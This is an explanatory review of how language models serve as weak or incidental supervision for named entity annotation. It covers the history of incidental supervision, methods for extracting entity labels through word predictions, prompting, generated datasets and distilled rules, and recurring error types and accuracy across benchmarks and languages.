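# Language Models as a Source of Weak and Incidental Supervision for Annotation

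## What is incidental supervision, and why look for it in language models?

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the stretches of text that name something and giving each one a type, such as person, place or disease. Programs usually learn it from annotations, which are labels that people attach to text by following a stated rule. Incidental supervision instead uses signals that exist for some other reason and happen to correlate with the task. Large language models look like a rich source of such signals because they learn to predict words in enormous collections of text, which is hard to do well without learning a good deal about names.

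### One annotated sentence

In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang explained the task of an early NER competition with a sentence that begins "Wolff, currently a journalist in Argentina, played with Del Bosque" and later names a football club, Real Madrid. An annotator marks four spans in this sentence. Each span is the exact stretch of text from an entity's first word to its last. Wolff and Del Bosque are persons (PER), Argentina is a location (LOC) and Real Madrid is an organisation (ORG). The competition also had a type called MISC for names that fit none of these.

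For a computer, the spans become one tag per word. B opens an entity, I continues it, and O marks everything outside:

| Word | Tag |
|---|---|
| Argentina | B-LOC |
| , | O |
| played | O |
| with | O |
| Del | B-PER |
| Bosque | I-PER |

The scheme cannot mark a name inside another name. In "University of Antwerp", the competition's annotators would usually mark the full name of the university but not "Antwerp" separately. Other projects mark both. Choices like this belong in a codebook, the written rules for what each label means and how to settle hard cases.

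Labels that people have made or checked, and that researchers accept as correct for scoring, are gold labels. Precision is the share of the entities a system marked that are right, and recall is the share of the true entities that it found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A marked entity counts as correct only if it matches the gold label exactly. Suppose a system gets Wolff and Argentina right, marks "Bosque" instead of "Del Bosque", and misses Real Madrid. Two of its three marked entities are correct, so precision is 67%. It found two of the four gold entities, so recall is 50%, and F1 is 57%. The partial match lowers both precision and recall, because "Bosque" counts as a false entity and "Del Bosque" as a missed one.

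When there are several entity types, micro-F1 pools all entities, while macro-F1 is the plain average of each type's F1. For example, Konooz, an Arabic corpus with 21 types, contains 12,077 mentions of national, religious and political groups but only 317 of languages. A system that missed every language name but made no other errors would score 99.8% micro-F1 and 95.2% macro-F1.

### What the labels cost

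*Konooz* (Jarrar, Hamad and Khalilia, 2025) describes the work behind that corpus, which has about 777,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from 16 varieties of Arabic. Five annotators, each with a master's degree in linguistics and earlier NER experience, worked on it for 15 months at $8 an hour, starting from tags produced by a program. Local place names were particularly hard. "Az-Zarqa Bridge", for instance, sounds like a bridge but is a geopolitical entity in Palestine, the type that covers towns and countries. Annotators had to look such names up or ask native speakers.

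The result was very high inter-annotator agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.984 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Group discussions and repeated correction of a model's output helped to produce that figure, so it probably overstates how often two people working independently would agree. Agreement can be much lower with cheaper labour. Lison, Hubin and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers tag financial news with nine entity types for *Named Entity Recognition without Labelled Data*. Despite a qualifying test, kappa was 0.39 for sentences with two annotators, and the researchers dropped one type, quantities, because the answers were so inconsistent.

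More complex labels take longer still. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), which annotates narratives in documents, budgeted four minutes per document for one task and ten for another, at €18.30 an hour. The slower task comes to about €3 per document, excluding the cost of training and supervising annotators.

### Signals that nobody made for the task

In *Incidental Supervision*, the computer scientist Dan Roth (2017) argued that the field would "never have enough annotated data" for all the models it needs. An expert may take five minutes to write out the meaning of one sentence in formal terms, and crowdsourcing this work is not realistic. For some tasks, nobody can define what to annotate, although anyone can judge the outcome that depends on it.

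Roth proposed using incidental signals instead. He meant weak clues that exist in texts and the world whether or not anyone has the task in mind, and that correlate with the task well enough for a suitable algorithm to learn from them.

His main example is transliteration, which means writing a name in another script. To learn how to write "Hussein" in Russian, a program would ordinarily need a long list of English names with their Russian forms, and for many pairs of languages no such list exists. But news services report the same events in many languages at about the same time, so daily counts of the English "Hussein" and its Russian counterpart rise and fall together, while counts of "Hussein" and "Russia" do not. Journalists produced this evidence without intending to help with transliteration. The counts alone are not enough, since "Iraq" may follow much the same curve as "Hussein".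 Similarity of sound helps to separate the two, and combining it with the counts can support a good model.

Wikipedia links are another example of incidental supervision. Editors add them to help readers, linking a mention of "Clinton" to the page for Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton or the Clinton nuclear plant. Each link is also a training example for a program that identifies which Clinton a text means.

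### Dataless classification

The nearest ancestor of today's practice is a method for sorting documents by topic that uses only the names of the topics. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, called it dataless classification. Ordinary classifiers treat a label as an arbitrary code, so that "baseball" might as well be "class 7". Chang and colleagues used what the word means. They turned both the label and the document into vectors, lists of numbers that record how strongly a text relates to each article in Wikipedia, and chose the nearest label:

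l\* = argminᵢ dist(Φ(lᵢ), Φ(d))

Here d is the document, lᵢ is the i-th label, Φ turns a text into a vector, and dist measures the distance between two vectors. The formula picks the label whose vector is closest to the document's.

On ten two-way choices between internet newsgroups, this method got 85.29% right with no labelled examples. A standard classifier trained on ten labelled examples got 71.71%. Comparing only the words, without Wikipedia, gave 65.73%, so the outside knowledge added almost 20 percentage points. Later, *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification* (Song and Roth, 2014) reported that a version which also learned from unlabelled documents was competitive with classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples.

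Chang and colleagues rewrote the newsgroup names by hand, for example changing "mac" to "macintosh apple". They regarded good label names as essential, much as the wording of a prompt matters when using a chatbot.

They also worked out when the method should succeed. They assume that each category has an ideal point, and that every document lies closer to its own category's point than to any other by at least a margin γ. The label's name approximates that point with an error of at most η. This error can affect both the document's distance to the right label and its distance to a wrong one, so the right label is still the closest as long as 2η is smaller than γ. A rough label name is therefore good enough if the categories lie far apart.

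The method breaks down when categories are too similar, or when a dataset defines a category in its own way. The newsgroups for Christianity and for religion in general were hard to tell apart. The words that best separated them in the labelled data included "koresh", "rutgers" and "thanks", which reflect who happened to post where, and that information isn't in an encyclopedia. Zero-shot labelling with a language model (labelling without any worked examples) has the same problem, because the model may have learned what "organisation" means in general but not what it means in a particular codebook.

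### Incidental, weak and distant

Weak supervision is a broad term for training on labels from cheap, noisy sources instead of careful human annotation. Lison and colleagues treat distant supervision as one kind of weak supervision, in which a program labels text using an outside resource such as a knowledge base. For example, a program might mark every "Komatsu" as an organisation because the name is on a list of companies, which would be wrong wherever the text meant the Japanese town. Their system combined the outputs of 52 labelling functions (rules, lists and programs that each assign labels) using a label model, which estimates how reliable each function is.

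Roth explicitly distinguished incidental supervision from distant supervision. Distant supervision automates only the labelling, and the model still trains in the standard way on a complete training set, whereas in the Hussein example there is no complete training set.

By that test, labeling a corpus with a language model is closer to distant supervision, and *Towards DS-NER* (2025) classifies annotation by ChatGPT that way. It seems most accurate to separate the model's knowledge of names, which is incidental at least in origin, from the labels it produces, which are weak supervision. Those labels are silver labels (machine-made and unchecked) until a person has reviewed them.

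### The proposal

Roth had already remarked that the same assumptions underlie word embeddings, an earlier technique that represents words by the words that appear near them. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict words, takes this much further. The model has to learn that a drug is likely to follow "the patient was given 50 mg of" and a court is likely to follow "the appeal went before the", even though nobody has labelled the names as drugs or courts. The proposal is to use this knowledge to produce labels without paying annotators.

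Some direct evidence suggests that language models already have this knowledge. *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh et al., 2025) left language models unchanged and trained a classifier with fewer than 300,000 parameters to identify entity spans from their internal states. Across 13 NER benchmarks, the classifier found 93% of the gold entities. Models of very different sizes and designs also gave similar span boundaries. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) found evidence that models develop mechanisms specific to entities, which work even for names absent from their training.

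The small classifier in ToMMeR found spans but did not assign types. It also learned from spans that GPT-3.5 had marked, so some of the agreement between models may come from those shared labels. On one benchmark, ACE 2005, recall fell to 42%. That benchmark counts pronouns as mentions and includes the article in "the president", whereas the classifier had learned to mark just "president". Codebooks set different rules for where a span starts, so recognizing a name is not enough to mark its span correctly.

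### Early claims about cost and accuracy

*Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, to label training data for smaller models. Labeling the sentiment of one film review cost about $0.002 with GPT-3, against $0.11 with a crowdsourcing service. Training a smaller model to the same performance cost 50% to 96% less in labels with GPT-3 than with human annotators. With an ample budget, human labels still gave the better model.

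None of the nine tasks was NER, and $0.11 is the price of quick crowd work. *Indirect Supervision from Generative and Retrieval Tasks* (Chen, 2023) cites older estimates of about $7 per label in general domains and $71 in proteomics. We can therefore infer little from savings over crowd workers on film reviews about expert annotation, where both the possible saving and the risk of error are greater.

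*Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) found GPT-3's labels a much poorer bargain for named entity recognition (NER) than for classifying film reviews. For NER, GPT-3 labeled 100 sentences about AI research with 14 entity types. BERT, a smaller and older language model, scored 23.08 when trained on those labels, against 42.00 when trained on human labels for the same sentences. GPT-3's labels cost $15.39, and Ding and colleagues estimated the human cost at $17 to $43. On film reviews, with only two labels to choose from, the same approach scored 87.75%, against 88.47% with human labels, for about a twentieth of the price.

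The best-known claim comes from Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023). They gave ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same instructions for sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and about thirty times cheaper.

"Accurate" here means agreement with trained political science students, and only on texts where two students had agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. On the relevance tasks, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two students, but consistent labels can still be wrong. The study shows that ChatGPT convincingly outperformed a weak competitor, but not that it could have replaced the students, whose labels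 were the standard throughout. None of the tasks involved finding spans.

More recent work has overtaken these results. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that language models given hundreds of worked examples in the prompt match or beat a BERT model trained with full human supervision on named entity recognition (NER). Their annotation method still starts with about a hundred human-labelled sentences, so some human labels are still needed, though far fewer than before.

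### Is it really incidental?

Roth and five colleagues took up the proposal in a 2023 tutorial, *Indirectly Supervised Natural Language Processing*. Their slides list as an open question whether existing language models can generate incidental supervision (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). But they also raised an objection. The original excitement about language models, they recalled, rested on the hope of getting around annotation, and "this is no longer true". The very large models use huge amounts of supervision, including human feedback on their answers, which costs more than the older kind of annotation did. In the tutorial's published outline, they accept that models like BERT probably do learn from text alone, but deny it for the models that generate text, which are the ones people now ask for labels.

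The objection is right about where the knowledge comes from, but it is less clear how much this damages the proposal. Feedback on whether an answer was helpful is not NER annotation, and a user with a new set of categories still gets labels without paying for a new training set. The more serious worry is that a model may have trained on the same texts or labels later used to test it, in which case a high score would partly reflect memory. Gilardi and colleagues added tweets from 2023 to their older sample to address this possibility.

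Another problem, according to the tutorial's outline, is that pretrained models supply incidental signals but nobody can choose what knowledge the models contain. In his part of the tutorial, *Incidental Supervision from Natural Text*, Zhou (2023) added that people seldom write down what is obvious, so text is a skewed record of what they know. As an example of a remedy, he described strict filtering that kept 1,475 of the 5,000 training instances GPT-3.5 had generated for a task about the order of events.

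The practical question in the slides is "when are they right?" For annotation, answering it starts with measuring reliability against gold labels under the codebook actually in use. Coverage needs a separate check, because a model can do well on people and places but miss the rare categories, where expert labels are most expensive and failures barely change micro-F1. The errors also have to follow known patterns. If a model always drops the article from "the president", a user can correct for it. The same number of errors in unknown places can bias a classifier or a research finding without anyone noticing.

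## How are entity labels obtained from a language model?

How researchers get a label from a language model affects which errors the label is likely to contain. The oldest methods read the model's word predictions directly, while most current ones ask for labels in a prompt. Other methods turn answers to questions into a dataset, or have a model produce rules that a computer can then apply without the model.

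The sentence "Thirty PD patients participated in the study" illustrates how they differ. It comes from *Distilling Task-specific Logical Rules from Large Pre-trained Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), and PD stands for Parkinson's disease. The correct result is a single span, "PD", with the type disease.

### Reading word predictions

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. A causal model, such as GPT, predicts each word from the words before it. Both produce a probability for every word in their vocabulary, and these probabilities contain hints about entity types. For instance, "asthma" is much more likely than "Tuesday" to fill the blank in "Thirty ___ patients".

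*Less than One-shot* (Peng, Wang and Shang, 2023) uses such predictions in a method called X-NER. The user supplies the name of each entity type and one example entity without a surrounding sentence, such as "asthma" for diseases. X-NER replaces a candidate span with the example and measures how much the model's predictions for the surrounding words change. In "Thirty PD patients participated in the study", replacing "PD" gives "Thirty asthma patients participated in the study", where "patients" is still easy to predict. Replacing "study" gives "Thirty PD patients participated in the asthma", which changes the predictions much more, so "PD" is the better candidate for a disease.

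The basic score is:

s = −Σₖ KL( f(xₖ | X) ‖ f(xₖ | X′) )

X is the original sentence, X′ is the sentence after the swap, and the sum runs over the words xₖ outside the span. The function f gives the model's probability distribution for a word. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical, so the best candidates have scores closest to zero.

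The final version of X-NER checks only the words next to the span and adds a second test in the other direction, putting "PD" into the phrase "The disease: asthma". On CoNLL-2003, a standard benchmark of Reuters news, 98% of the 1,000 top-ranked location spans were correct with the second test, compared with 64% without it.

The top-ranked spans then serve as silver labels for training an ordinary tagger. This tagger reached an F1 of 60.2 on CoNLL-2003, compared with 56.3 for a tagger trained on labels from early-2023 ChatGPT, which was given the same examples. Zhang and colleagues later measured a higher F1 of 67.5 for GPT-4o on the same benchmark with no examples.

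Masked models did considerably better at this than causal models of similar size. A causal model reads from left to right, so swapping "PD" cannot change its prediction for "Thirty", and it loses half of the evidence. X-NER is also slow, because it tests many spans in every sentence, and it can wrongly pick out "New York" inside "New York University".

*ELLEN* (Riaz, Dumitru and Surdeanu, 2024) uses a masked model more simply. It first uses a pattern to find runs of proper nouns, optionally joined by a preposition. It then masks each run and tries names from a short list for each entity type, using only names that split into the same number of tokens as the run. It averages the model's probabilities over the tokens of each name and labels the run with the type of the most probable name.

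For the example sentence, the program would fill the blank in "Thirty ___ patients" with "asthma" and other diseases, as well as people, places and nationalities. One weakness is that a nationality also fits, as in "Thirty Dutch patients". The blank hides "PD", so the model cannot use what it learned about the abbreviation. The proper-noun pattern would also miss "asthma" or "diabetes" in running text, because they are common nouns.

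On its own, this technique scored 56.4 on CoNLL-2003's development data. The full system, which adds linguistic rules and repeated retraining, reached 76.9 on the test data. The masking step relies on ten names per type that an expert chose in less than half an hour, although Riaz and colleagues call it fully unsupervised. People also wrote the pattern and the rules. The model learned which names fit which contexts during pretraining.

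### Prompting for spans

Prompting lets the model use both the name and its context. The user writes an instruction such as "mark every disease" and gets back text, which a program then has to turn into positions in the original sentence. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sort the output formats into three families:

| Format | Output for the example sentence | Main risk |
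|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Thirty `<disease>PD</disease>` patients participated in the study. | The model changes the text while copying it |
| Indexing | Characters 8–9: disease | The model miscounts |
| Matching | PD: disease | The string is altered, or occurs more than once |

Counting is the least reliable. On a multilingual NER benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B scored 82.8 with tagging, 81.7 with matching and 27.7 with indexing. Inserting position numbers into the input raised indexing to 70.0. (These scores give partial credit for overlapping spans, so they are not comparable with exact-match F1.)

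Copying fails in less obvious ways because models tend to tidy up text. One input contained the French town "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, but Llama returned "Saint-Gaudens". An exact search for that string in the input finds nothing, so the label is lost even though the model recognised the entity correctly. Looser matching can recover some of these cases, but it may also attach a label to the wrong text.

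Repeated strings cause a different problem. Suppose the same text later mentions a "PD rating scale", and the codebook excludes the names of tests. The answer "PD: disease" then doesn't show which "PD" it refers to. Semin and colleagues also asked for an occurrence number. On an artificial task full of repeated strings, this raised Llama's score from 48.5 to 86.5. It did not clearly help on NER, where such ambiguity is rarer.

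Another remedy is to ask the model to include a few neighbouring words with each span, such as "Thirty PD patients", and search the input for those words. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, compared this with tagging on six datasets, two of them for NER. With the context format, 8.5% of the listed spans came with a context that was not in the input. With ordinary tagging, 34.6% of the model's copies differed from the input, and they discarded all the spans in those copies.

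The paper's own method prevents such failures by restricting the model's output. At each step, the model can only copy the next characters of the input or write part of a valid tag. After "Thirty ", it can open a disease tag or go on to "PD", but it cannot write "Parkinson's". Only 0.022% of 255,312 outputs failed, all because the model never finished its reasoning or its answer. Models that copy text poorly gain the most. For example, the score of the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, rose from 11.3 to 56.4 on CoNLL-2003.

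A span that exists in the text can still be the wrong one. On both NER datasets, constrained tagging was less accurate on average than the context format and more often chose wrong boundaries. It also needs control over each step of generation, which a chat service that returns only text does not allow. With such a service, asking for context and checking that it occurs in the input seems more practical.

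In this route, pretraining supplies the knowledge that PD is a disease, and people supply the codebook, which sets rules such as whether to label the disease name in "PD patients". The names of the entity types also need care. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2026) describes several large datasets that language models annotated, one of them in 91 languages. Their label sets contain many synonyms and overlapping categories, so a project with three fixed types would have to map those labels onto its own types.

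### Adding worked examples

Worked examples can convey a codebook's conventions without stating them. Zhang and colleagues tested how far this goes by putting up to 500 labelled sentences in a tagging prompt. The table gives GPT-4o's exact-match F1 with randomly chosen examples, next to a BERT model trained on each benchmark's full training set:

| Benchmark | 0 examples | 5 | 100 | 500 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
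| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 67.5 | 76.3 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| MIT Restaurant | 58.1 | 66.7 | 72.3 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| MIT Movie | 59.3 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 72.1 | 61.2 |
| WNUT 2017 (social media) | 47.9 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 50.3 |

The training sets contained between 1,000 and about 14,000 sentences, but BERT is still a modest standard of comparison. The best system that Zhang and colleagues list for CoNLL-2003 scores 94.3.

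Choosing the most similar examples for each sentence worked better than a random set when there were few examples, but the gap narrowed as the number grew. Choosing by similarity also requires a large pool of labelled sentences, which makes it much less useful when labels are scarce.

On sentences about AI research, moving from no examples to 100 raised F1 for researchers from 83 to 91, but for metrics from 5 to 76. The model probably already knew what "mean squared error" is, but did not treat such phrases as named entities until the examples showed that they count as entities in this dataset.

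### Correcting labels in stages

Zhang and colleagues then used this kind of prompt to annotate new text in five subject areas: AI, literature, music, politics and science. For each area, they used 100 human-labelled sentences as fixed examples and had DeepSeek-V3 label 2,000 Wikipedia sentences, half similar to the human-labelled ones and half random. A BERT model trained on these labels averaged 83.0 F1.

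They also tried to improve the labels by sending some of them back for correction. To choose which, they averaged the log-probabilities that the model had given to the tokens of each sentence's tagged entities. The half of the sentences with the lowest averages went through one of these procedures:

| Procedure | What the model does | BERT's average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Labels each sentence once | 83.0 |
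| Self-consistency | Labels the sentence three times, and a majority vote decides | 83.7 |
| Self-correction | Reviews its labels for all errors at once | 83.8 |
| Error-aware refinement | Checks for spurious, missing and mistyped entities in separate steps | 84.8 |

The separate checks were introduced after early attempts in which the model was simply asked to check the labels and fix any errors. It deleted valid entities and changed correct types, apparently because the prompt implied that something was wrong, and recall dropped noticeably. The self-correction procedure in the table adds descriptions of common errors and ten worked examples, four of which need no change. This procedure helped a little, so the evidence counts only against open-ended correction.

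Error-aware refinement uses three prompts. The first removes wrongly tagged entities, targeting a persistent error in which the model tags capitalised phrases such as "Table 1" as names. The second adds missing entities, and the third corrects types. Each prompt includes examples of only the error it targets, and its instructions limit the model to changes it is confident about. For the example sentence, the first prompt should remove a label on "Thirty", the second should label "PD" if it has no label, and the third should correct the type of "PD" if it was labelled as a chemical.

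None of the three checks targets entity boundaries, so if the first pass marked "PD patients" as the disease, the mistake could pass all of them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left boundary errors out of the checks because partly correct spans are still useful for training. That is reasonable if the aim is to train a better tagger, but less so if the labels are the final product.

Correction also helped when the model labelled test sentences directly, without training BERT. The average was 62.2 with no examples, 79.4 with 100 examples, and 81.9 with 100 examples and the three checks. Most of the improvement came from the human-labelled examples. The same human labels also provided the corrected versions used as examples in the checking prompts.

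In the cost estimate for the AI domain, 100 human-labelled sentences cost $42.85, and 1,000 machine-labelled sentences add only $4.13. Using far fewer human-labelled sentences would be risky, because quality rose steeply up to about 75 to 100 of them and then levelled off.

### Questions that produce a dataset

Before prompting worked this well, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Questions Generate Named Entity Recognition Datasets*, started from a question instead of a text to label. Their system, GeNER, works in four steps:

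1. The user writes a question for each kind of entity, such as "Which disease?".
2. A retrieval system built for question answering represents the question and the phrases of Wikipedia as vectors. It returns the phrases that match best, with the sentences that contain them.
3. The phrases become a dictionary, and a program marks every occurrence of them in the collected sentences. A sentence retrieved for "leprosy" may also mention "Hansen's disease", which then gets a label too.
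4. A tagger trains on these labels and relabels the sentences, and a second tagger trains on the new labels. Repeating this reduces the noise.

The sentence about PD patients is not used until the tagger is finished. If the dictionary contained "Parkinson's disease" but not "PD", the tagger would have to recognise the abbreviation from the words around it.

Broad questions such as "Which organisation?" work less well than separate questions about sports teams and companies, because benchmarks define "organisation" differently. Kim and colleagues studied 100 labelled examples from each benchmark to write suitable questions, and used nine for CoNLL-2003. They also wrote ten clean-up rules, such as splitting phrases at "and". The system handles ambiguous names crudely. If it retrieves "Washington" seven times as a person and three times as a place, it labels 70% of the name's occurrences as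 persons, regardless of context.

On a benchmark of disease names, GeNER scored 67.9. An earlier system that started from a small list of known entities scored 44.3, one with an expert dictionary scored 71.4, and full human annotation gave 88.5. GeNER's result was good for so little effort, although Kim and colleagues also used labelled validation data to choose settings. GeNER retrieved the entity names from Wikipedia, so pretraining contributed less here than in the other routes. It mainly helped match questions to phrases and gave the tagger a better starting point.

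### Rules and code

With prompting, every new sentence needs another call to the model. A rule needs the model only once, when it is created. Chen and colleagues obtained their first rules from a masked model by asking it to complete two versions of the example sentence:

- Thirty ___ such as PD patients participated in the study.
- Thirty PD and some other ___ patients participated in the study.

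For the first, the model suggests words such as "diseases", "disorders" and "conditions". The program learns which target type each word belongs to from how often they appear together. If both versions lead to the same type with enough confidence, and the phrase is common enough in the corpus, the program creates a rule labeling the string "PD" as a disease.

Sentences that match the first rules then provide material for finding more. For "PD", the candidates are:

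| What the rule looks at | Rule |
|---|---|
| The string itself | "PD" → disease |
| The preceding word | after "thirty" → disease |
| The following word | before "patients" → disease |
| The part of speech | proper noun → disease |
| The grammatical relation | modifies "patient" → disease |

Several of these rules are plainly bad on their own, since "thirty" can precede almost anything. The framework gives each rule a score of (M/N) × log₂N, where N is the number of sentences the rule matches and M is the number in which its label agrees with the framework's own confident labels. A rule that agrees in 48 of 64 sentences scores 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, while one that agrees in all of 4 sentences scores only 2. The formula favours rules that apply widely, even if they are somewhat less accurate. A rule can also score well by repeating a mistake in the confident labels.

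People choose the target types, sentence templates, kinds of rule and general scoring method in this framework, but they don't write the starting rules. On three benchmarks, the framework did better than earlier systems that began with hand-written rules.

In newer systems, a model writes the labelling functions as programs. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) tried several ways of prompting a code-generating model to do this and reported promising results compared with human-designed functions. It tested classification and relations between entities, but not finding spans. *The ALCHEmist* (2024) also asks for programs instead of individual labels, and claims in its title that this is 500 times cheaper. It criticises ScriptoriumWS for needing more human effort to write the prompts. A direct prompt can also serve as one labelling function and vote alongside such programs.

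Labeling with a program instead of prompting a model saves more money as the amount of text grows. At the rate Zhang and colleagues paid, about $0.41 per 100 sentences, prompting a model to label a million sentences would cost roughly $4,100. The cost of writing a program doesn't depend on the number of sentences, and running it costs almost nothing. For a few thousand sentences, prompting is cheap enough that the saving hardly matters.

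The better reason to use code may be that people can inspect it. Suppose a model writes a function that labels any capitalised abbreviation before "patients" as a disease. It labels "PD patients" correctly, but anyone reading the function can see that it will also mark "UK patients" and "ICU patients" and miss "patients with PD". Adding an exception for countries and hospital departments corrects all the affected labels at once. When the labels come from a prompt, it is hard to tell from one wrong label where else the model has made the same mistake.

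## How accurate are the labels, and what mistakes recur?

Language models often find the right entity but don't label it as the codebook requires. In two broad tests from 2026, the best models averaged an F1 of about 0.5 without worked examples when only exact matches counted. In one of those tests, human annotators averaged 0.74 when compared with each other. Many of the models' mistakes come from consistently applying the wrong rule.

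### Four kinds of error

A sentence from the CoNLL-2003 news benchmark reads "Inter will be without suspended French defender Joceyln Angloma". The gold labels are organisation for Inter (a football club), miscellaneous for "French" and person for "Joceyln Angloma". A model can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing mention | "French" gets no label |
| False mention | "suspended" gets the label miscellaneous |
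| Wrong type | "Inter" gets the label location |
| Wrong boundary | "defender Joceyln Angloma" gets the label person |

Exact-match F1 penalises a model more for giving an entity the wrong type or boundary than for missing it entirely. Suppose a model labels two of three entities correctly. If it misses the third, precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80%. If it finds the third but gets the type or boundary wrong, precision, recall and F1 are all 67%. Yet someone correcting the labels by hand would probably prefer the second error.

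The example comes from Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, who divide the four kinds further into eight. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the 14,041 training sentences of CoNLL-2003 and compared its errors with those of BERT-MRC, an older tagger built on BERT:

| Error | Share of Llama's errors | Share of BERT-MRC's errors |
|---|---|---|
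| Wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| False mention | 25.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong boundary | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| Missing mention | 13.7% | 45.5% |

(The boundary figures are what remains after subtracting the other three.)

BERT-MRC missed the name "Marcello Cuttitta" in a sentence about Italy recalling a player, while Llama found it. Zhan and colleagues credit Llama's broader pretraining, which would also explain why it marks more things that the gold labels leave out. Neither model invented names absent from the text or types not on the list.

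Both models were trained on thousands of examples and scored above 93 F1, so these are shares of a small number of errors. A model that has only a prompt may make a different mix of errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) uses the same four categories and finds that the mix changes with the dataset and the prompt.

### Too many mentions in English, too few in Korean

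Universal NER is a volunteer project that labels persons, locations and organisations in many languages under one set of guidelines. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the same guidelines as the human annotators and deliberately did not tune the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, did best, with an average F1 of 0.497 against the main human annotator of each dataset. GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, came second and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite third.

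On one set of English sentences, people marked 682 entities and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. Even if the model found all 682, its precision would be only 54% and its F1 0.70. Blevins and colleagues suspect that it marked many phrases that are not names, such as generic references to organisations. Capital letters may also contribute, since the models tested in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* tended to tag capitalised phrases such as "Section 3" as names.

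In Hebrew and Korean the pattern reversed, and all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did. A model that marks 60% fewer can find at most 40% of the entities people marked. The models may do worse because neither language has capital letters, which are a useful cue, but this is only a guess. A correction that helps in one language can therefore do harm in another. For example, deleting doubtful mentions would probably improve GPT-5 Mini's English labels but make its Korean labels worse.

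### Right entity, wrong boundary

Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026), in *NER-D*, combined 13 German datasets from areas including law, medicine, archaeology and farming. They tested three open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Besides exact matches, they counted partial matches, where the type is right and the wording is nearly the same. The averages below cover 12 of the datasets:

| Model | Exact F1, no examples | Partial F1, no examples | Exact F1, five examples | Exact F1, fine-tuned |
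|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.430 | 0.607 | 0.470 | 0.732 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.481 | 0.624 | 0.542 | 0.747 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.507 | 0.663 | 0.560 | 0.731 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.504 | 0.658 | not tested | not tested |

Allowing partial matches adds 14 to 18 points, so boundary errors account for much of the shortfall. On one set of medication records, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 0.561 to 0.834. Even with partial matches, average scores for models given no examples stay below 0.67, so the models were also missing entities, inventing them or giving them the wrong type.

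Accuracy varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 mini's exact F1 ranged from 0.168 on German administrative texts to 0.862 on short sentences about Switzerland. The label set and the way people had applied it seemed to matter more than how specialised the subject was, since specialised subjects were not consistently harder than general ones.

The administrative dataset, for example, has a label for conditions, which can run over several clauses. Brinner and colleagues also split its documents into single sentences, which removed context that the task often requires, so the test design partly explains the low score. In a dataset of court decisions with 16 closely related entity types, the models found most of the entities but tended to assign each one too many types, and precision was low.

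Gesese, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NERdME*, found that boundary errors vary greatly by type of entity. They labelled the documentation of 200 software projects and tested older models on it, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models were given no examples, the best F1 for conference names was 77.4 if any overlap counted but only 47.6 for exact matches. For software licences, it barely changed, from 87.3 to 86.2. This may be because licences have short, standard names, whereas it is less obvious whether a conference's name includes the year or the word "Proceedings".

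Japanese clinical text produced the lowest scores. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (November 2026) reports that MedGemma-27B, the best model when given no examples, reached an exact F1 of 0.218 and a relaxed F1 of 0.337. Every model given no examples did worse than the BERT taggers used for comparison. After fine-tuning, the eight larger models reached exact F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.88.

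### The models of autumn 2026

Most of these scores come from small or inexpensive models, and the strongest current models may well do better. However, NER tests that compare the models released in autumn 2026 with human labels are hard to find.

*CCFinance* (November 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol to mark company names in the openings of 250 news articles. On 60 articles that the model labelled twice, the two sets of spans agreed with an F1 of 95.7%. This score measures only consistency, because there were no human labels to compare with. The second pass also had access to examples from a pilot.

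Studies of other annotation tasks suggest that labels can be consistent without being accurate. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in October 2026 to apply a codebook to instructions that programmers write for AI agents. In a comparison with human coders from an earlier study, kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between the models but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and people. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement among several independent people, because the models may misread the codebook in the same way.

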